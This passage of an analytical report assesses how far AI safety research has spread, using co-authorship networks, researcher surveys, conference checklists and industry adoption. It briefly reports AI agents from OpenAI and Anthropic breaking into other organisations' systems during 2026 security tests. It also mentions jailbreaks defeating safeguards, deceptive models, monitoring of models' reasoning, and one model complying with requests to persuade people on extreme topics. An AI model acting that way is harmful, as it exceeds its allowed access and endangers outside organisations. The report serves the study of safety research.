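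Personal counts such as PIRA Blog's are useful mainly for finding these records. Its categories overlap, its keywords match some unrelated papers, and its total of 5,410 posters is 55 more than the number of papers ICLR says it accepted. The official areas show what authors thought their paper was mainly about.

However, adding up the papers in the official safety areas would not measure how widely safety research has spread across subfields. ICLR combines safety with alignment, fairness and privacy, while ICML lists several of these separately, so their totals aren't comparable. An author may also submit a paper on safe robots under robotics, which would leave it out of the safety total.

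Combining the authors' areas with the Tracker's classifications would be more useful. One could then calculate the fraction of papers the Tracker counts as safety in each area and year, and from that the concentration ratio. If the ratio stayed near 0.2 for robotics and near 2 for language models, the growth would be mostly in one subfield. If the ratios for most areas moved towards 1 as the overall share rose, safety would be spreading across subfields.

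## Whether researchers and conferences have changed

Co-authorship records, opinion surveys and conference rules are more direct evidence than paper counts of whether AI researchers in general share a concern for safety. Paper counts can't show this, even when broken down by subfield.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors from 6,442 safety and ethics papers that appeared at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, linking any two authors who wrote a paper together. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers in the collection. They left out anyone with only one paper, which cut the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564.

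The paper's main measure is homophily, the fraction of collaborations that join researchers from the same group, which was 83.1%. By a rough calculation from its figures, this would have been about 51% if the same researchers had kept the same number of collaborations but chosen their partners at random. So safety and ethics researchers strongly prefer to work within their own group.

However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, were mixed, and the homophily figure seems not to count them as a separate group. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If there were only two groups, these percentages would mean that for every 100 links between safety authors there were about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups. Links within a group would then make up 177 of every 213, or 83.1%, which matches the published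 figure. Roytburg and Miller therefore almost certainly either ignored the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If they ignored them, they left out the people most likely to connect the two fields, which makes the divide look deeper than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, linking papers that share an author. Homophily was lower, at 71.2%, and fewer than half of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper. They attribute this to a small number of people who publish on both sides, since one such person can connect many papers.

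### What chance alone would produce

Any network has some clusters and bottlenecks, so Roytburg and Miller compared theirs with two null models, which are randomized versions of the network, running each 1,000 times. The first kept every link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept each author's number of links but randomized whom they were linked to.

A small network shows why both are useful. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat work on safety and have all written papers with one another, and so have Dan, Eve and Fay, who work on ethics. Cat and Dan have also written a paper together. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. Across all 20 ways to give three of the six people the safety label, homophily averages 40%, and it reaches 86% only with the real labels or with the two groups' labels swapped. So the high homophily depends on who works on what.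 But every path between the trios runs through Cat and Dan whatever labels people have, so that bottleneck comes from the shape of the network and isn't evidence of a divide between fields.

Something similar seems to be true of the real network. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels and 38.3% with random partners, so most of the concentration exists because a few prolific people connect the whole network, and only about five percentage points relate to the division between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller take the concentration as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% no longer lay on any of these paths, which they present as evidence of fragility, but the same thing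 happened in both null models.

Distance is a better test of separation. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, a real but modest gap. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, lower than for the mixed pairs, so safety and ethics authors are not simply two closed camps. Ethics researchers seem to work in scattered groups, while safety researchers form a denser network. After seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same group was no longer statistically significant.

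### The gap between safety and the rest of AI

The network contains only safety and ethics papers, so it can't measure how far safety researchers are from the rest of AI. A robotics professor who had written two safety papers with her students and 30 grasping papers with other people would look like a safety specialist who works only with other safety researchers, because only the two safety papers would appear in the network. Researchers also disagree about which papers belong in the safety group. Silva and Oduro put most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety into other classes.

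No published study seems to have measured this second gap, although the data exist in the full collection from which Roytburg and Miller drew their papers. One could calculate what fraction of the co-authors of safety researchers in that collection have never written a safety paper themselves. The result would need comparing with the same figure for other specialities, because researchers in vision or reinforcement learning also tend to work with people in their own field. If safety researchers worked with outsiders at least as often as those researchers do, that would be good evidence that safety had become an ordinary part of AI.

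Roytburg and Miller left out authors with just one paper in the collection, who made up 8,401 (87%) of the 9,634 people they classified as pure safety authors. Many of these could be people who usually work on something else, which would fit the falling proportion of safety papers with ties to specialist organisations. But some must be students at the start of their careers, and others will have had further safety papers that the collection missed. The proportion was almost the same among pure ethics authors, at 86%, so the pattern isn't specific to safety.

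### What researchers say about safety research

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The surveys defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, beyond any reduction that comes from making them more capable.

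The latest survey was published in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. 72% of them wanted more or much more safety research, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers a similar question.

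| Year of answers | Whom the survey invited | People who answered the question | Wanted more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 (separate survey) | Authors from two conferences | Up to 524 | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors from two conferences | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | Authors from five conferences and a journal | Up to 1,580 | 72% |

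The large rise came between 2016 and 2019, well before ChatGPT. A change in wording may explain part of it, since the 2019 survey defined "AI safety" differently. But AI Impacts kept its own question almost unchanged and found the same rise by 2022, which is too large to be due to chance. The differences since then are within the margin of error.

Safety's share of papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker grew sixfold between 2022 and 2025, from about 1%, yet researchers' support for safety research hardly changed over the period covered by the surveys. A change in researchers' opinions therefore does not explain the growth in papers well. Most researchers already approved of safety research when very few of them published any, and something else, such as easy access to chatbots, probably led more of them to publish it.

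The steady proportion is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, the question is about priority relative to the present, and the field has grown. Someone who wanted a fixed amount of safety research should have become less likely to ask for more. Since the proportion didn't fall, researchers may have raised their idea of how much is enough, or they may not have noticed the growth. Second, the question doesn't mention trade-offs. Respondents can easily say that society should do more of something worthwhile, but their answers might be quite different if they had to choose which other research to cut.

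In the same surveys, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want, and asked how this problem compares with others in AI. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than others. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This is roughly what one would expect if respondents took safety seriously but left the work to others.

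In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Support for safety research also didn't imply support for a slowdown. In the 2024 answers, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the future with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed.

### Who answers the surveys

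All of these surveys had low response rates. About 20% of those invited took part in 2019, 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies.

A low response rate would matter most if people who care about safety were much more likely to reply. In the 2024 survey, a majority of everyone invited would want more safety research as long as at least about 48% of those who didn't reply did. To overturn the result, support among non-respondents would have to be 24 percentage points lower than among respondents, which is possible but would be a large bias.

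Articles such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* have criticized the surveys, mainly because of headlines about human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents were paid, so even people with no interest in risk had a reason to reply. AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would lower the 2023 result only from 70% to 67%.

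AI Impacts also found that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction as everyone else. That is reassuring about the extinction question, but it doesn't show that they had typical views on safety research. Two funders of safety work, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the research. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because money for such surveys is easy to find.

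Portfolio reports that the sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers' views may differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. This small, prominent group can't represent the whole field, but the interviews suggest that a survey of conference authors could miss some of the strongest concern.

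### Which dangers worry them

Researchers who approve of "safety research" could have very different ideas of what it is for. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference to their answers. Either they already thought of safety broadly or they were happy to support work on bias as well.

When asked about particular dangers, researchers put social harms and misuse first. In the 2024 answers, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of each of several other dangers, including dangerous groups with access to engineered viruses, authoritarian control and inequality. Fewer, 46%, were this concerned about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, which is a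 central problem in frontier safety.

Existential risk looks like a much smaller concern in other surveys. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. The team found that AI researchers rank risks much as the public does, and concluded that they are more "normal" than public debate suggests.

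The two surveys are compatible because they measure different things. An open question with room for one answer measures what people think of first, while a list of dangers to rate measures what they will agree is serious once someone mentions it. The open question is the harder test of whether safety has become a shared concern, and frontier safety does badly on it. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited responded, and that the team seems to have excluded a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts is hardly a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias in either direction.

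These questions don't cover what researchers do in their own work. A vision researcher can want society to spend more on safety and worry about deepfakes, yet never test her own models for safety problems or for their use in deepfakes. Conferences try to change this with rules that require every author to consider a paper's effects.

### From impact statements to checklists

Before such rules existed, authors almost never discussed how their work might do harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. About 15% connected the work to a need in society, and about 1% discussed its potential for harm. The sample contains only influential papers, but other researchers tend to imitate those.

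In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers should expect authors to describe both the negative and positive effects of their work. NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea in 2020 and required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethical review.

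In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors indicate whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society and answer questions about limitations, data, code and computing power. They can answer "no" or "not applicable", and an honest "no" is not in itself a reason to reject the paper. Later versions also cover safeguards for models or data that people could easily misuse, and NeurIPS now rejects papers submitted without the checklist.

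In 2024, ICML required papers to include an impact statement. It supplied a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to report, saying that the work could have many consequences for society but none that they need to highlight. The presence of a statement is therefore no evidence that a paper's authors have thought about those consequences.

Researchers have studied the 2020 statements more closely than anything since, because the requirement was new and applied to everyone. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed how specific a sample of the statements were, how certain they sounded and what remedies they proposed. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. These subjects are closer to AI ethics than to frontier safety, as the requirement's wording invited.

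In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the ethics statements from all the NeurIPS papers of 2020 and compared how willing authors in different countries, institutions and subject areas were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that a requirement to write these statements needs clear guidance and the right incentives. An author may fear that describing a serious danger in her own paper will give reviewers a reason to reject it, and she can avoid that risk by writing two bland sentences.

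### Safety tracks

AAAI, one of the large general AI conferences, has also held special tracks on safety. It had one on safe and robust AI in 2023, widened it to "safe, robust and responsible AI" in 2024, and had one on AI alignment in 2025. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023. It is still small. Roytburg and Miller's collection includes 130 papers from SaTML, compared with 1,473 from two AI ethics conferences.

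A special track is good evidence that organisers expect a steady supply of safety papers and consider them legitimate. It is weaker evidence that the concern is shared because, as with a workshop, people who work on other things can ignore it. Roytburg and Miller complain that calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, even at a conference founded to bring the two together. They want joint tracks with mixed panels of reviewers.

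### Concern or compliance

About 1% of influential papers discussed harm, and later a conference required every author to consider it. That shift came from a change in the rules and would have happened even if no researcher had changed her mind. One could gauge how concerned authors are by looking at what they do when the rule is relaxed. Suppose 1% of papers discussed possible harms before a requirement, 90% did while it was in force and 20% did afterwards. The requirement would have had a lasting effect on about a fifth of papers, and most of the other papers that discussed harm would have done so only to comply. NeurIPS switched from a statement to a checklist in 2021, which allows a similar comparison, though an imperfect one because the checklist still prompts authors to think about harm.

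The content of a paper is a more direct guide to whether researchers are concerned about safety. They can meet the impact statement requirement by writing that face recognition "could be misused", but reporting the system's error rates for different groups or withholding the model requires them to spend time or give something up. One could sample papers from subfields outside safety and count how many contain a test for a risk named in their impact statement. A rise in that number would be much better evidence of routine concern than universal completion of checklists.

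Researchers who consider misuse only because a conference requires it may still come to care about it. A doctoral student who has to fill in a checklist for each paper will have considered misuse several times by the time she graduates, which most of her supervisors probably never did at her age. Medical researchers had a similar experience with ethics committees, which many of them first saw as paperwork. But students can also end up copying the same wording from one paper to the next, and ICML's stock sentence makes that very easy.

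## Whether wider adoption makes AI safer

Safety papers make AI safer only if they contain something useful and the people who build AI systems use it. More researchers working on safety could help with both, but they could also produce thousands more papers that change the systems very little.

### More people and methods

*What Is AI Safety?* argues for an open field by comparing three imaginary research communities. One works only on catastrophes, another accepts only the methods of safety engineering, and the third takes on any project that would reduce harm from AI. The paper concludes that the third would do the most good because it can choose from every kind of project. It could study autonomous agents, for example, which have no counterpart in traditional safety engineering. If work on catastrophes reduces harm the most, the third community would prioritize it anyway.

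The argument that wider adoption makes AI safer depends on people choosing projects by how much harm they would prevent. But the pressure to publish quickly favours work on jailbreaks over harder problems such as deception, and newcomers will feel it too. If most of them study jailbreaks, the field will grow while deception stays neglected. The narrow mix of topics at the main conferences suggests this is a real danger.

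Newcomers can still bring methods that specialists lack. The safety policies of leading AI companies now refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) found significant limitations in the alignment community's attempts to borrow the idea, then applied methods from those industries to a safety case covering deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. This is decent evidence that people from another discipline can find faults that specialists have missed, although a better-argued safety case won't necessarily stop a dangerous release.

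### Review and measurement

Review at general conferences should improve safety research, because some reviewers don't share the safety community's assumptions and may question claims that specialists would accept. But reviewers usually want numbers, and researchers can end up improving a number instead of reducing the danger it was supposed to measure.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. This doesn't necessarily mean that users see half as much harm, because researchers have seldom checked how such scales relate to harm outside the test. A developer might get the same drop by making thousands of slightly rude replies polite while leaving the few that encourage suicide. The paper also found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test one exchange at a time, though harm can build up over a long conversation.

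High scores on standard safety tests can also be misleading. In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests. But on AILuminate, another test, nearly every system did worse when the testers used jailbreaks, and some fell by a full grade or more. A researcher might raise a model's HELM Safety score from 0.95 to 0.97 and have a publishable result without making the model any harder to attack. The *Safetywashing* study also found that some safety scores rise because models become more capable.

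Researchers don't seem to value benchmarks above all other safety work. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers on the safety of language models and found that those presenting benchmarks had less influence on average by all five of its measures, including citations. Jailbreak benchmarks were an exception on some measures. Benchmark and non-benchmark papers both influenced more than four scientific fields on average, so people outside the speciality do read this work, but citations in other fields don't show that it is used in products.

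### Influence on companies and governments

Companies and governments may find safety harder to dismiss once it is an established research topic. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Stanford HAI lists fully operational government safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. All these organisations need people who can design and judge safety tests, and a larger research field can train them.

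A framework only helps if the company follows it, and many measures are voluntary. The International AI Safety Report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier promises unevenly. They did best on showing where content came from, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more critical. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and no company received more than a C+. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger limits. Of the eight companies in the previous edition, four received a lower grade, three the same grade and one a higher grade. Grades therefore fell overall despite the growth in safety research, though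 the two editions were only half a year apart and the newer one added two indicators.

The institute campaigns on existential risk, and not everyone accepts its standards. Mistral, which came last in the index, publishes its models' weights so that other businesses can adapt them and add their own controls. The company said the index penalises this approach, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

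The experts also questioned the value of interpretability and of monitoring models' written reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". This is a serious objection to the current mix of research, since interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences. But research on detecting deception could still save lives, as smoke alarms do when people act on them, if companies were willing to withdraw a model that failed the test.

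### Safety methods in industry

The fullest evidence on whether research reaches practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025.

Use of research tools has clearly grown. Before 2022, few practitioners knew of free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which help developers check whether a model treats groups fairly. Since 2023, studies have found practitioners using such tools in daily work and adapting them to their own products. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Repeat interviews like these are better evidence of change than two surveys of different people.

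But many practitioners use the tools badly. Some ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding any of them, then used the results to claim that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. Data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools that they didn't fully understand, and explained away their models' suspicious behaviour.

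Of the 161 studies, more than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 found the available guidance and tools too abstract for real projects. Some researchers have dealt with this second problem by designing tools with the people who will use them. One team worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps developers spot possible harms while building an early version of a product. Only 19 of the studies proposed a tool for a particular application, industry or stage of development. If abstraction is the main obstacle, adapting an existing method to hospitals or banks might do more good than inventing another general one, even if conference reviewers find it less original.

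Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Deng and colleagues describe fairness testing, explanation and documentation practices in the most detail. Their findings may not apply to frontier safety, where a few large companies do much of the work.

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) checked whether 50 widely used image generators added watermarks or similar marks, a safety method that lets software recognise an image as made by AI. The techniques were already well developed, but only 19 of the systems (38%) used them adequately, and only 4 (8%) properly labelled deepfakes.

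Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that companies have conflicting incentives about watermarking AI-generated images. Customers often want images with no sign that AI made them, but companies that train their own models have a reason to mark images, because a model can get worse if its training data contain too much AI-generated material. So watermarking research had reached some products before the European Union's AI Act required watermarks, but a workable technique was not enough to make most companies use it.

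Safety methods can also have drawbacks. Stanford HAI describes a study in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers added random noise during training. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. In a survey of which methods hospitals use, this would count as progress on privacy, even though some patients would be worse off.

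Researchers will rarely discover such effects if they don't study systems in use, and Silva and Oduro found that very few safety papers do.

### What leading developers report

Leading developers report their models' capabilities much more consistently than their safety. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had published for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Developers had published 36 of 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of 63 possible responsible-AI results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks.

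As Stanford HAI points out, developers do run their own safety evaluations, attack their own models and test alignment, but they rarely publish the results in a form that others can compare. A developer might also have good reasons to use something newer than BBQ, the test of social bias on the list, because its scores partly reflect reasoning ability. Still, a customer can't tell from the published results which model is hardest to misuse, though she can easily find out which is best at mathematics.

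Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documents that developers publish with these models. Developers often warn in the safety section that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it, what went wrong or which attacks defeat its safeguards. Developers who do this use the vocabulary of safety research but leave businesses that build on their models to rediscover the faults themselves.

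Ordinary companies seem to be making more formal progress. In a survey of business leaders for the same Stanford HAI report, the share of companies without any responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge and training, which 59% mentioned. More researchers with safety experience could help by teaching or moving into industry, even if nobody at these companies reads their papers.

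### More papers or better papers

The Tracker's team recommends working on the quality and relevance of safety research, not only its volume, and the data support part of this advice. In 2019, a programme that produced 100 extra safety papers would have increased the total from 9 to 109. In 2026, the same programme would have added about 10% to the 999 papers already counted. Also, most of the growth has come from people with no visible tie to specialist organisations, so many new papers would probably appear without such a programme.

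The topic counts also suggest that relevance matters. The team found only nine papers on control in eight years of conferences, so ten more good ones would more than double the number, while ten more on interpretability would add little to the 657 it found on that topic. But getting more papers on control may require recruiting new researchers, perhaps from computer security, because interpretability researchers may not want to switch.

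The data contain very little information about the quality of the papers. The team scored each paper on how central safety was to it, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still be wrong or useless. The data also don't show whether outsiders' papers are worse than specialists', or whether quality has fallen as the field has grown. Growth might slow if programmes stopped recruiting, because some independent researchers may first have learned about safety from a course or a colleague in one of those programmes.

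To test the advice, experts could rate a random sample of safety papers for soundness and usefulness without seeing who wrote them. If ratings had fallen since 2019, or if most papers were sound but few were useful, the case for working on quality and relevance would be much stronger. If the papers were mostly good but too few people worked on some important problem, recruitment would make more sense.

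### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These were failures of practice, since the companies had let capable agents run in test environments that didn't contain them. It is unclear from these incidents whether more safety papers would help. Stricter procedures would probably have helped more than new research if engineers had neglected known precautions, but better research on control might have prevented some of the break-ins if those precautions were too weak. We also can't judge the effect of existing research without knowing how many incidents there would have been without it, and we can't learn that from a handful of cases at companies with their own safety teams.

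### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs to measure harm, or something closely connected to it. Incident counts are an obvious measure, but they are hard to interpret. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If AI use grew by more than 55% over the same period, the number of incidents per use fell. Journalists may also have reported a larger share of incidents in 2025.

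Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a better measure for misuse, which they call harmful capability uplift. It is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, beyond what conventional tools already provide. In a simple experiment,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with conventional tools only

Suppose researchers give volunteers a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If 20% succeed with a search engine and 30% succeed when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 10 percentage points. If a new safeguard reduces the 30% to 22%, it has removed 8 of those 10 points. Measuring this reduction would be much more informative than measuring the fraction of harmful prompts that the chatbot refuses, because people may get what they need by rephrasing a question or splitting it into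 parts.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether new models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, an improvement on earlier ones, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. All three companies had access to the same published research, so its existence alone can't explain the difference. The companies must have differed in how they used it, or in what they did privately. The test didn't measure whether the models' attempts would convince anyone.

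Researchers could compare problems as well as companies. Suppose the failure rate falls from 30% to 12% on problems that attracted many new papers, and from 25% to 15% on problems that attracted few. Then

estimated effect of research = (30 − 12) − (25 − 15) = 8 percentage points

This estimate is fair only if both rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. That is doubtful because researchers often choose problems that already worry companies and regulators, who would have acted on them anyway.

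The effect of regulation is especially hard to separate from that of research. Only 12% of companies in Stanford HAI's survey said that no regulation or standard had influenced their responsible-AI decisions. Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners often cite legal risk to persuade managers to pay for this work. The watermarking study offers one way to separate the two effects, since its measurements predate the EU's requirement. If many more image generators add watermarks once they have to, the law will probably be the main cause, because the techniques already existed. Most popular generators are available in the EU, so there may be few unaffected systems to compare them with. Researchers could instead compare the adoption of watermarking with that of an equally mature safety technique that no law requires.

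Company spending causes a similar problem. A company that hires 50 safety researchers will probably publish more papers and also release safer products, even if nobody who builds the products reads the papers. The best solution is an experiment within one company, which could give a published safety method to half of its product teams, chosen at random, while keeping budgets and deadlines similar for all teams. Outside testers would then look for the same failures in every product without knowing which teams had the method. Each trial would measure the value of only one method, but a few dozen trials of different methods would give a fair idea of how much published research helps. They would provide a new kind of evidence on this subject, since only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment.
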